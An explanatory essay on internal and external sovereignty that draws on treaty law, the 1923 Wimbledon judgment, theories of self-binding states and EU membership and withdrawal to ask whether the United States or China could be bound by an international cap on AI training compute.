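# Internal and external sovereignty, and whether states can be bound by international authority over AI

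## What internal and external sovereignty mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core definition of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command and be obeyed, not merely the strength to force people. Lawyers and political theorists usually distinguish internal from external sovereignty. A state has internal sovereignty if it holds the highest authority over the people and institutions within its borders. It has external sovereignty if no outside authority stands above it, apart from international law itself. Japan has both, because Japanese institutions make the final decisions about what happens in Japan and no foreign government has the right to give them orders.

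The distinction is useful in the debate over AI, where one question is whether the United States or China could accept a rule that it could not later overrule. Neither has yet had to answer it. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in near-identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). (The American statement says "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for AI in general, where the Chinese one says "AI".) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, and that neither side explained how this would work. Commitments of this kind leave both governments free to change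 their minds. Supporters of a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, checked by foreign inspectors, would hope that it removed that freedom.

A state can have internal sovereignty without external sovereignty, or the reverse. Stephen Krasner's *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001) gives examples of both. In a protectorate, the local government may govern its people firmly, but it lacks independence because a stronger state controls its foreign policy. In the 1990s, other states still recognised Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as independent, although its government had little effective authority at home.

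A government can lose control of a country and still have the legal right to rule it, so the Zaire example needs careful reading. AI policy raises problems of both control and legal authority, which are easy to confuse. A government that cannot keep up with its own AI companies lacks control, while one that must obey an international inspectorate has accepted an outside authority. The two problems are connected because a government can keep its promises about AI only if it can make its companies comply with them.

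### How the idea turned outwards

The French jurist Jean Bodin gave the first systematic account of sovereignty in 1576, during France's wars of religion. Krasner notes that rioters in Paris had almost killed him four years earlier. Bodin's remedy was a single authority with the last word on the kingdom's laws. Armin Cuyvers stresses in his Leiden doctoral thesis, *The EU as a Confederal Union of Sovereign Member Peoples* (2013), that this theory concerned only ruler and subject, not dealings between rulers. Bodin even allowed one sovereign to intervene by force in another's territory. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who also wrote in a time of civil war and published *Leviathan* in 1651, likewise left relations between states out of his theory.

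Bodin's ruler was less absolute than his reputation suggests. He was subject to divine and natural law, could not tax at will, and had to honour contracts with his subjects. On Cuyvers's reading, however, he could not bind his future self. States face the same question of whether a sovereign can bind itself whenever they sign a treaty, and an international court had to address it in 1923.

Writers on the law of nations, including Francisco de Vitoria, Francisco Suárez, Alberico Gentili and Hugo Grotius, applied the idea of sovereignty to relations between states. Bodin had asked how to establish a supreme authority inside a country. In Cuyvers's account, these writers assumed that every territory already had one and asked how these authorities should deal with each other. Vitoria died thirty years before Bodin's book came out, but Cuyvers offers his phases as a convenient ordering and doesn't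 claim that history had to follow it.

Many accounts date the system of independent states to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy broadly defends that date. Krasner rejects it because he finds almost nothing in the settlement about leaving other states alone. He credits the principle of non-intervention to two eighteenth-century jurists, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff. The United States formally accepted the principle only in the 1930s. The Charter of the United Nations now includes it, prohibiting attacks on a state's political independence and sharply restricting intervention in its domestic affairs.

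### Two ideas or one?

While a king held both kinds of sovereignty, people had little reason to distinguish them. Cuyvers argues that the two later developed in opposite directions. Inside states, political thinkers replaced the king with an abstraction such as the people, which has to delegate because it cannot act for itself. This made it possible to divide power. His main example is the American constitution, under which one sovereign people gives some powers to the federal government and others to the states. From outside, the state came to be seen as a single unit. International lawyers asked whether it controlled its territory and population, not how it was organized internally, and came to regard it as absolute in a way that Bodin's king never was.

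The difference between the two ideas of sovereignty was hard to see while every delegated power remained inside the state. It became clear when European integration moved some of the member states' powers to outside institutions. The external idea treats sovereignty as indivisible, so a state that gives up these powers has lost it. The internal idea treats the transfer as another delegation by the people, to a more distant institution. Cuyvers concludes that much of the supposed conflict between sovereignty and European integration comes from confusing the two ideas.

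The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Cuyvers quotes, shared his view and thought it a "gross inaccuracy of language" to use one word for both internal and external sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats them as aspects of a single thing, always present together. In *What is Sovereignty?* (2013), the philosopher Christopher Morris calls the distinction commonplace but still finds it unclear how best to understand the notion. Protectorates and failed states support Cuyvers's view, since it is hard to see how the two could always be present together if a country can have one and hardly any of the other.

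Cuyvers's argument is more limited than it may seem. He writes with the openly normative aim of giving the European Union a theory to justify and guide it, and on his own account a conflict remains, now between the two kinds of sovereignty. A people that delegates power over AI to an international body is still the source of that power, but a better definition of sovereignty will not settle whether the people can take the power back when the body objects.

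### Krasner's four meanings

Krasner distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to AI policy.

| Kind of sovereignty | What it consists in | An example from Krasner | In AI policy, according to Yew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Authority within the state, and the ability to make it effective | Zaire/Congo lacked it in the 1990s | Control over data and computing infrastructure at home |
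| Interdependence | The ability to control movement across borders | Somalia lacked it in the late 1990s | Rules on data that leave or enter the country |
| Vattelian | The exclusion of outside authority | Eastern European states lacked it under Soviet domination | Freedom from dependence on foreign AI systems |
| International legal | Recognition by other states, and with it the capacity to make treaties | European Union members used it to create common institutions | Alliances, and joint work such as the AI guide that Singapore and Rwanda developed for small states |

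Internal sovereignty corresponds roughly to the domestic kind. External sovereignty, meaning independence from outside authority, is closest to the Vattelian kind, which Yew and colleagues call "Westphalian", Krasner's older label. The last column also shows why talk of "sovereign AI" can mislead. Companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres and language models, which may reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers but have little to do with who has authority over it. A state could own every chip on its territory and still have signed a treaty that restricts their use.

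Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". A state can use one of these goods, international legal sovereignty (its standing to make agreements), to give up some of another, Vattelian sovereignty. The members of the European Union did this when they set up a common court, and the same exchange matters for any AI treaty. Krasner calls it "contracting" when each ruler's concession depends on the others keeping theirs, and he distinguishes this from coercion and from a strong state imposing terms on a weak one. A mutual limit on AI between the United States and China would be a contract in his sense. Its effect would depend largely on what the law lets a state do after signing.

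### What a state takes on when it signs a treaty

Most of the general rules of treaty law are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though the American government accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The official British text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), contains the articles that any binding AI rule would depend on.

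A treaty binds only states that consent to it, by signature, ratification or some similar act. If other states obtained that consent through the unlawful threat or use of force, the treaty is void. Two thirds of the states present at an international conference can adopt a treaty's text over the objections of the rest, but adoption fixes only the wording, and a state that lost the vote can decline to join. Likewise, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. By default, then, a majority cannot bind a state against its will. But states can agree in advance, by writing it into the treaty, to a supranational authority, meaning a body above states whose decisions bind even members that voted against them.

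Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform. If the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI systems, and Congress later passed a statute lifting the cap, American officials might have to follow the statute. The United States would still be in breach of the treaty, and a serious enough breach would entitle China to end or suspend it. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, but it does not help a state that has only changed its mind.

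Under Article 54, a party may withdraw from a treaty as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, which sets out when, how and with what notice a party may leave. Under Article 56, if a treaty has no such clause and no provision for its own termination, a party may not leave unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. The UN Charter is one example of a treaty without a termination clause.

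Article 62 sets strict conditions for invoking a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how these articles would apply to a treaty that caps the computing power used in AI training. He thinks one likely ground for invoking Article 62 would be that a state outside the treaty had gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. This legal argument looks weak, because an outside rival catching up is among the first things negotiators would think of, so a party can hardly call it unforeseen. A state that wants protection against that danger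 would do better to have the withdrawal clause cover it.

Finke expects governments to insist on such a clause anyway, because their view of the risks and benefits of AI is likely to change faster than their views in other fields. He suggests four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond before an outsider overtook them. He also warns that states are more likely to violate a treaty that preserves too little sovereignty. This warning has some force because the Vienna Convention provides little enforcement. If parties dispute a withdrawal and cannot settle the matter within a year, either side can usually take it to a conciliation commission, whose report does not bind them. Finke assumes that no member can switch off another's AI hardware, in which case a state's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage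 its reputation.

### Four questions to put to any arrangement

Two legally binding agreements can leave a state with very different amounts of freedom, depending on the answers to four questions.

1. Who decides? A state may keep the decision for itself, or may have handed it to a court, an inspectorate or a council of members. Someone also has to decide whether a state has broken the rules, and it need not be the same body.
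2. Can the other members outvote a state? A state with a veto has agreed to bargain. A state without one has agreed to obey decisions that it may dislike and cannot yet know.
3. May a state leave, and how? Some writers hold that European Union members remain externally sovereign because they have a right of exit, a legal power to leave by their own decision. Notice periods, required reasons and the consent of others can all narrow that right.
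4. What does leaving cost? Exit is effective only if a state can carry it out in practice and survive it. A country might have every right to leave an AI agreement and lose its supply of advanced chips on the day it did so.

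## The Wimbledon judgment of 1923: does a treaty limit sovereignty or use it?

The question of whether a sovereign can bind itself reached the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1923. This was the League of Nations' court at The Hague and the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923) sets out the facts, which neither side contested. A French company had chartered the English steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores from Salonica to the Polish naval base at Danzig. On 21 March 1921 the German director of traffic on the Kiel Canal, which links the North Sea and the Baltic, refused to let the ship through. Poland and Soviet Russia had been at war, and Germany, as a neutral, had issued orders in July 1920 that banned the transit of arms to either side. The *Wimbledon* waited eleven days while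 diplomats argued, then sailed round Denmark.

Germany had built the canal on its own territory, and until 1919 it alone decided which foreign ships could use it. Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty Germany signed after losing the First World War, required Germany to keep the canal open, on equal terms, to the merchant ships and warships of every country at peace with it. The treaty also let any interested power take a dispute about the canal to the League's court. Britain, France, Italy and Japan did so in January 1923, after the German government had itself suggested doing so. This was the Court's first contested case, according to Time's *World Court Kiel Canal Suit*.

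### Germany's argument and the Court's answer

Germany's lawyers argued that the right of passage was a servitude, a property law term for a right over someone else's land, such as a right of way. They wanted the judges to read any such burden on sovereignty as narrowly as possible, leaving Germany's rights as a neutral untouched. The Court declined to decide whether servitudes exist in international law. It accepted that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly in case of doubt, but found no doubt here. Article 380 excluded only countries at war with Germany. The Court reasoned that the drafters had therefore considered war, and would have written another exception for wars between other countries if they had wanted one.

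The lawyers also argued, more boldly, that neutrality was a "personal and imprescriptible right", meaning one that a state cannot lose or give away. They said it was an essential part of sovereignty, and that Germany could not have renounced it in advance. On this view the wording of Article 380 hardly mattered, because no state could promise, however clearly, to limit its freedom of action in a future war between others.

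The Court rejected this argument in a passage that international lawyers still quote. It held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by agreeing in a treaty to do, or not to do, a particular act. Such a treaty restricts the state by requiring it to use some of its sovereign rights in a certain way, but "the right of entering into international engagements is an ...". Germany had used its sovereignty to sign the treaty, so it could not then cite that sovereignty as a reason to ignore the terms.

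The judges supported this with examples from two other canals. A convention of 1888 kept the Suez Canal open to every ship in war and peace, and nobody thought that the Ottoman Empire, the sovereign there, gave up its neutrality when warships of countries at war passed through. The United States had also let such warships use the Panama Canal before it entered the First World War. Germany's own position was awkward because it claimed the right to stop merchant ships carrying arms, but not the warships of countries at war.

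The passage concerns a promise about a "particular act", whose content Germany could read before signing. It does not address a state's agreement to obey whatever another body later decides. The judges also did not discuss whether Germany had promised freely. They wrote of obligations that it had "accepted", although the victors had dictated the terms.

### The dissents and the damages

Nine judges supported the judgment and three dissented. In a joint dissent, Dionisio Anzilotti of Italy and Max Huber of Switzerland agreed that a state may sign away some of its freedom in wars between other countries. But they thought the consequences could be so grave that judges should never presume such a promise. They argued that governments usually write treaties on trade and transport with peacetime in mind, so in an emergency a state may take temporary measures to protect its neutrality or its defences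 unless the treaty clearly forbids them.

The third dissenter was Walther Schücking, whom Germany had appointed to the bench for this case. Schücking (1923), in *Opinion dissidente de M. Schücking*, treated the right of passage as a servitude and argued that its holders must respect the vital interests of the state that bears it. Germany badly needed to stay neutral in a war so close to its borders. At home, workers' organisations had resolved to stop arms shipments by force, the police and army had not always controlled the unrest, and no ship could pass the canal's locks without German labour. He added that the cargo belonged to the Polish state, so letting it through would have wronged Russia, which had not signed the Treaty of Versailles, and that no one can validly promise to violate a third party's rights.

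None of the three dissenting judges adopted the German theory that sovereignty makes such promises impossible. They disagreed with the majority about what Germany had promised, and about which exceptions a court should read into a promise whose text has none. That disagreement matters more for future treaties than the German theory, which all twelve judges passed over or rejected.

The Court ordered Germany to pay France 140,749 francs and 35 centimes within three months, for thirteen days' hire of the ship and its extra fuel. The governments that won the case had asked for a higher rate of interest in case Germany paid late. The judges refused, saying that the Court "neither can nor should contemplate such a contingency". Germany then asked the committee that supervised its war reparations for permission to pay. The committee, which answered to the war's victors, refused in November 1923.

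### Independence in the Customs Union opinion

Eight years later the same court had to define independence. The 1919 peace treaty forbade Austria to give up its independence without the consent of the League's Council. In 1922, in connection with an international loan, Austria also promised not to grant any state exclusive economic advantages that threatened that independence. In March 1931 it agreed to form a customs union with Germany, and the Council asked the court whether this was lawful. In *Customs Régime between Germany and Austria* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that it was not, by eight votes to seven according to *The Customs Union Advisory Opinion*, an editorial comment on the case. All eight judges in the majority relied on the 1922 promise, and seven of them thought the plan would also breach the peace treaty. The opinion had little practical effect,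 because the German and Austrian governments had dropped the plan two days before it came out, as Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1931).

The majority took Austria's independence to mean its existence as a separate state with the "sole right of decision" in economic, political, financial and all other matters. The Court offered this only as a reading of the Austrian peace treaty. As a general definition it would be too strict, because almost any treaty takes some decision out of a state's sole control.

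A more useful definition came from Anzilotti, who voted with the majority but gave his own reasons. In *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, he wrote that independence, also called external sovereignty, is the normal condition of states and means that "the State has over it no other authority than that of international law". He contrasted it with the condition of dependent states, such as vassals and protectorates, on which a superior state can legally impose its will. Treaty obligations, however many or heavy, do not create that relationship. Austria had accepted severe economic and military restrictions in 1919 and was still independent, because the restrictions did not put it under the other parties' authority.

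Seven dissenting judges took much the same view of sovereignty. Adatci, Kellogg and colleagues wrote in *Dissenting Opinion* that sovereignty without any treaty obligations is "impossible and practically unknown". Every member of the League had accepted important limits on its freedom without giving up its independence. They thought the customs union was another such limit, and complained that the majority never explained how it would endanger Austria. The judges largely agreed about what sovereignty is, but still split almost evenly over this treaty.

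Fassbender (2023), in *Are the EU Member States Still Sovereign States?*, thinks most international lawyers would still accept the idea behind Anzilotti's definition, that a sovereign state is subject only to international law. As a test, the definition has two weaknesses. First, it ignores dependence in fact, as Anzilotti acknowledged, so a country that relied on one foreign supplier for every advanced chip would count as fully independent. Second, it says a state remains independent under the authority of international law but not under the authority of a "group of States", and the authority of an inspectorate or council created by treaty could be described as either.

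### Can a sovereign bind itself?

The judges assumed that promises between states are binding. Philosophers have found this harder to explain, because a sovereign has no superior to enforce its promises. Cuyvers notes that even Bodin expected a sovereign to obey a court's decision in a contract dispute with a subject, although nobody could force him to.

Hobbes stated the difficulty most sharply in chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, where he argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Whoever can release himself is already free, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". This is a strong argument about a ruler's own laws, and it also explains why a government's unilateral pledge on AI gives so little assurance. It does not carry over to treaties, because when two states make a promise to each other, each can be released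 only by the other. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that a person escapes a covenant either by performing it or by being forgiven. His doubts about treaties come instead from the lack of a common power to enforce them. He calls leagues between states lawful, and profitable while they last, but thinks them valid only until one side has just cause to distrust the other.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel developed that doubt in his *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821). He accepts that states ought to keep their treaties. But no judge stands above them, only arbitrators whose authority depends on the parties' consent, so the principle remains an "ought" and states alternate between honouring their treaties and suspending them. The *Wimbledon* case is an apparent counterexample, since a court ruled against Germany, but Hegel could fairly reply that the Court had jurisdiction only because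 a treaty gave it, and that its judges would not consider what to do if Germany failed to pay. He shows that obligations between states are insecure, but not that they are absent, because a state that ought to keep a treaty has an obligation to keep it.

In *The Law of Nations* (1758), Vattel argues that a person remains free and independent even when he has to honour engagements he made voluntarily, and that the same is true of states. Several states can even join in a perpetual confederacy, as the Dutch provinces and the Swiss cantons had done, and each remains sovereign although their common decisions restrain it. The comparison with a person works well for ordinary promises but fails at the extreme, because someone who voluntarily sold himself into slavery would not be free afterwards. Consent at the start is therefore not enough. It also matters how much control a state gives up, which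 is the question Anzilotti tries to answer with his definition. Vattel's example also implies that sovereignty does not depend on a right to leave, since the members of a *perpetual* confederacy can be sovereign.

The jurist Georg Jellinek tried to explain how treaties could bind states without any authority above them. In *Die rechtliche Natur der Staatenverträge* (The Legal Nature of Treaties, 1880), he traced their force to self-limitation, by which a state's own will creates its obligations. This fits the Court's remark that a state uses its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, but it is open to Hobbes's objection. If the state's will is the only source of the obligation, it is hard to see why a change of will should not end it. Jellinek did not think that states could drop treaties at will, but he did hold that an obligation gives way when it conflicts with the state's highest purposes.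 Governments would decide for themselves when that had happened.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave what seems the best answer, in chapter 10 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a state is sovereign only to the extent that international rules leave it free, so one has to look at the rules before saying how sovereign it is. Similarly, nobody can know how free an English or American citizen is without knowing English or American law. Hart thought earlier writers had made the mistake of starting from the word "sovereign", taking it to mean free of all legal limits, and then wondering how a sovereign state could have obligations. Fassbender recounts that the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen made a similar complaint in 1925, objecting to people who deduced from the concept of sovereignty that a state could not submit to an international court.

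Hart also replied to the idea of self-limitation. A promise creates an obligation only if there is already a rule that those who use certain words must do what they say. That rule cannot itself come from a promise, since that promise would need another rule to make it binding. States also have obligations they never chose. A new state is bound by the general rules of international law from its first day, and a state that acquires its first coastline becomes bound by the rules about territorial waters.

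One objection to Hart is that his rules exist only as long as states generally treat them as binding, and powerful states may do so only when it suits them. Hart would accept that the rules depend on states treating them as binding. Whether such rules exist is a question of fact, and as evidence he pointed out that governments base claims on them, admit breaches and demand compensation. Germany treated the treaty as binding in 1923, when it argued about the meaning of Article 380 and then sought permission to pay. The Court also relied partly on what states had done at Suez and Panama. But even if Hart is right, a rule may not survive when a great power badly wants to break it.

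### Three meanings of "bound"

Much of this disagreement comes from using "bound" to mean three different things: that a state has an obligation and does wrong if it breaks its promise, that it cannot lawfully revoke the obligation on its own, and that other states can make it comply.

| | Does a treaty create an obligation? | Can the state revoke it alone? | Can others make it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
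| The *Wimbledon* majority | Yes | Not at issue, though the judges accepted permanent restrictions | The Court awarded damages and assumed payment |
| Hobbes | Yes, until there is just cause for distrust | No, the other party must release it | No, for lack of a common power |
| Hegel | Yes, as an "ought" | In practice, since each state follows its own will | No, for lack of a judge with power over states |
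| Vattel | Yes | No, and a union may be perpetual | Only through other states' own efforts |
| Jellinek | Yes, by the state's own will | Yes, if its highest purposes require it | No |
| Hart | Yes, under rules that states accept | It depends on the rules | Sometimes, but the obligation exists either way |

None of these writers denies that a treaty can create an obligation. Germany's lawyers came closest, and only for a right they considered essential. The serious disagreements are about revocation and enforcement, which governments can partly settle when they write a treaty.

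### A promise to cap AI training

Suppose the United States and China sign a one-sentence treaty in which each promises never to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Once in force, the treaty binds both states, but on the Court's reasoning neither has lost its sovereignty, because each promised to refrain from a particular act and knew what the act was.

Now suppose war breaks out between two other countries, and China decides it needs a larger model to protect itself. The *Wimbledon* majority would probably hold China to the cap, because the text has no exception for war. Anzilotti and Huber would ask whether the parties had clearly meant the cap to apply in such a crisis, and might allow a temporary breach if they had not. Negotiators should say in the treaty whether the cap holds in wartime, because a one-sentence promise would leave judges to guess what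 the parties intended.

Whether either government can revoke its obligation depends on the treaty's other terms. Without a withdrawal clause, the default rules of treaty law would make it hard for either to leave without the other's agreement. If the treaty let each leave on four months' notice, either could end its obligation alone, but a state that started the forbidden training run in the third month of notice would still be breaking the treaty. Such an obligation is weaker than a permanent promise, but it is more than Hobbes's argument allows for, because the state cannot free itself whenever it likes.

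Making either country comply would be the hardest part. Hart observed that organised punishment works inside a state because individuals are roughly equal in strength, so the law-abiding majority can overpower an offender. States are far less equal, and no coalition could safely force the United States or China to shut down its data centres. Other countries could cut off trade or chips, and the other party could lift its own cap, though that might be the outcome both had hoped to prevent. Compensation would not help much either. The Wimbledon's cargo eventually reached Danzig, and a court could put a price on the thirteen days the ship had lost. It would be much harder to value the lead that a forbidden model had given its owner, and payment would not make the model disappear.

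The example is also simpler than a real agreement might be, because its cap is fixed. AI developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power, so the two governments might want a council that could lower the cap later. If that council included other countries and decided by majority vote, the United States or China could be bound by a limit it had voted against. Neither government would have known that limit when it signed, and the Court's remark about a "particular act" would no longer clearly cover what they had promised.

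## The European Union, which members may leave

The members of the European Union are already subject to the kind of council that might one day lower a limit on AI training. Each of the 27 states has promised to obey laws that common institutions write after it joins, and the other members can adopt many of those laws over its objections. Since 2009, the EU's treaties have stated that any member may leave. Several national courts have cited that right as evidence that members are still sovereign, and the United Kingdom used it to leave in 2020.

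### How European law reaches inside a state

An ordinary treaty binds governments and usually leaves each country to decide whether and how its own courts apply it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, gave European law a stronger effect in two judgments in the 1960s, when the Union was still the six-member European Economic Community.

The earlier case began, according to Maastricht University's *Van Gend en Loos case*, as a rather technical dispute over the customs classification of a chemical. A Dutch importer complained that it had paid a higher duty than the treaty allowed. In its *Judgment of 5. 2. 1963*, the European Court of Justice called the Community "a new legal order of international law" and said the states had limited their sovereign rights in certain fields for its benefit. Community law could therefore give rights to individuals as well as to states. Under this principle,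 which lawyers call direct effect, a company or citizen who would gain from a European rule can ask a local judge to apply it without waiting for a government to complain.

The other case began as a dispute over an electricity bill. Italy had nationalised its power companies in 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of them, argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty. The Italian government replied that a Milan court had to apply Italian law and could not refer the matter to European judges. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the European Court of Justice held that no national law, "however framed", could override law that came from the treaty. Otherwise the members' obligations would be "merely contingent", because any parliament could cancel them with an ordinary statute. The treaties do not contain this rule, known as primacy, but EUR-Lex's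 official summary, *Precedence of European law*, calls it a cornerstone of EU law.

Because of both doctrines, the United Kingdom's highest court ordered the government in 1990 not to apply part of an Act of Parliament to Spanish-owned fishing companies. The doctrines would also change the outcome of the earlier example, in which Congress lifts an agreed cap on AI training by statute. If the treaty had direct effect and primacy, American judges would have to set the statute aside, and a rival AI company could ask them to do so.

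The *Costa* judgment also describes membership as "a permanent limitation" of the states' sovereign rights, which is hard to reconcile with a right to leave. But the case concerned a state that wanted to stay in the Community while passing laws that contradicted Community rules. The judges did not consider a state that left, giving up the benefits of membership along with the obligations.

Majority voting adds to the effect of these doctrines. Government ministers, meeting in the Council, adopt most EU laws jointly with the elected European Parliament. In the Council, a law usually needs the votes of at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Treaty changes, taxation and most foreign policy still require unanimity. A regulation such as the EU's AI Act applies in every member state, including any that voted against it.

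In September 2015, the Council decided to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic voted against the plan. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, but Hungary never accepted any of the asylum seekers. The vote bound Hungary in law, but the other members could not make it comply.

### The German court's answer

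The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, strengthened the EU's institutions and introduced the right to withdraw. Members of the German parliament were among those who asked the country's Federal Constitutional Court to stop ratification. The court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* found the treaty compatible with the German constitution, but required that parliament get a larger say in EU decisions before Germany ratified it.

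The court reasoned that the EU has only the powers that its members have given it, and that they remain "masters of the Treaties". The EU cannot give itself new powers, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* (the competence to decide on one's own competence). The judges accepted that a parliament approving such a treaty can only outline a programme, because nobody can predict everything the institutions will do. Such an open-ended commitment goes well beyond the promise about a "particular act" in the *Wimbledon* case. But the court required the programme to be specific enough for voters to hold parliament responsible for it. Where the treaty allows governments to replace unanimity with majority voting, Germany's representative may agree to the change only with parliament's approval.

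Any transfer of power also had to be revocable in principle. The court distinguished leaving the EU from secession, in which part of a state breaks away. A departing member would merely be leaving an association of sovereign states, based on "revocable voluntary commitment". It would need neither a reason nor the other members' consent, and only the departing state could judge whether it had followed its own constitution. The judges concluded that the right to withdraw "underlines the Member States' sovereignty" and shows that the EU has not become a state. If Germany joined a European federal state, it could not take back the powers it gave up. Only the German people, deciding directly, could approve such a step.

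The court also said that, while Germany remained a member, it could declare an EU law inapplicable there if the EU institutions had clearly exceeded their powers or the law violated the core of the German constitution. In May 2020 it ruled that a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank, and the European judgment approving it, had exceeded the EU's powers. The dispute ended after the bank gave a fuller justification. The *Costa* judgment allows no national law to prevail over EU law, while the German judges accept the primacy of EU law only as far as their constitution permits, and no higher court can settle the disagreement. The German position protects the country's independence, but if all 27 members used the same power freely, their obligations would become as contingent as the European judges feared.

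### The Czech and Latvian courts

Other courts reached similar conclusions about withdrawal. The Czech Constitutional Court (2008) held that a treaty would be unconstitutional if it allowed an international organisation to change its own powers at will, and found that the Treaty of Lisbon did not. According to Dixon's *Article 50 and Member State Sovereignty* (2018), the judges also saw the withdrawal clause as explicitly stating that the members remained sovereign. A group of senators then brought a second challenge, arguing in part that a state was no longer fully sovereign if it had to follow a set procedure before leaving. In *Treaty of Lisbon II* (2009), the court upheld the treaty again. On Dixon's account, it thought that leaving overnight would be arbitrary, and that a state which had enjoyed rights under the treaties also owed the other members an orderly departure.

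The Latvian court had taken much the same view in April 2009. It called a period of notice "indispensable", because Latvians living or trading elsewhere in the EU would otherwise lose their rights at once. These courts treated the notice period as protection for people who had relied on membership, including citizens of the departing state.

The Czech judges, however, openly disagreed with the German list of powers that a state may never transfer and with the German view that sovereignty remains essentially national, according to *The Czech Constitutional Court's Second Decision on the Lisbon Treaty*, an introduction to the ruling. Václav Klaus, then the Czech president, had already complained that the court avoided saying whether the country would remain sovereign, and that it had come up with a new theory of sovereignty shared between the EU and its members.

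### The exit argument

The courts' remarks about withdrawal suggest a general argument, which runs as follows:

1. A state is externally sovereign if outside authorities, apart from international law itself, can bind it only while it consents.
2. If a member of a union may leave by its own decision, the union can bind it only while it consents.
3. Therefore such a member remains externally sovereign, even though it shares authority inside its territory with the union.

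The argument explains why Germany's position differs from that of a protectorate, which cannot dismiss the state that controls it. But the first premise is too broad. The Caribbean island of Nevis has a constitutional right to leave its federation with Saint Kitts if two-thirds of voters agree in a referendum. About 62 per cent voted for independence in 1998, narrowly missing that threshold. Nobody regards Nevis as a sovereign state because it has this right. Germany, by contrast, was a sovereign state before it joined the EU, the Community's successor, and it still has its own army, diplomats and seat at the United Nations. A right to leave can help a state keep its sovereignty, but it does not give sovereignty to a territory that had none. The first premise should therefore cover only states that were sovereign when they joined and have kept the other features of statehood.

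The second premise also needs a qualification, because a member that has given notice may have to obey the union's laws for another two years. The usual reply, that the member agreed to this delay when it joined, is incomplete, because a country could also agree to a fifty-year notice period and leave a later generation bound by that choice. Two years is easier to defend because people and businesses need some time to rearrange their affairs. The argument works for a notice period that serves this purpose, and gets weaker as the period grows longer.

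The argument also does not show that sovereignty requires a right to leave. The European treaties had no withdrawal clause before December 2009, and lawyers disagreed about whether a member could leave at all. It would be strange to say that France regained its sovereignty when the clause took effect. Fassbender thinks the problem never arose, because nobody had assumed that a state could be compelled to stay. Even if he is wrong, Vattel's perpetual confederacies suggest that states may remain sovereign for other reasons.

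### How the United Kingdom left

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union sets out how a member leaves. The member first decides to leave under its own constitutional rules, then notifies the European Council, which consists mainly of the members' heads of state or government. The EU negotiates a withdrawal agreement with the departing state. The European Parliament must consent to the agreement, and the Council of the EU must approve it by a qualified majority. Membership ends when the agreement enters into force. If there is no agreement, it ends two years after the notice, unless the departing state and all the other members agree to a longer period. A state that later wants to return has to apply like any other country.

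British voters chose to leave on 23 June 2016. The prime minister, Theresa May, gave notice on 29 March 2017, so the two-year withdrawal period was due to end in March 2019. The House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times, and the other members agreed to a series of extensions. The United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020 but continued to follow most EU law, without a vote on it, until the end of that year. It could decide alone to leave, but it needed the other members' agreement on the terms of its departure and any extra time.

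During the negotiations, a group of mostly Scottish politicians asked whether the United Kingdom could still withdraw its notice to leave. The Council and the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that it could do so only if the European Council unanimously agreed. They feared that a government might otherwise cancel its notice just before the deadline and give a new one to restart the two-year clock, or threaten to cancel in order to get better terms.

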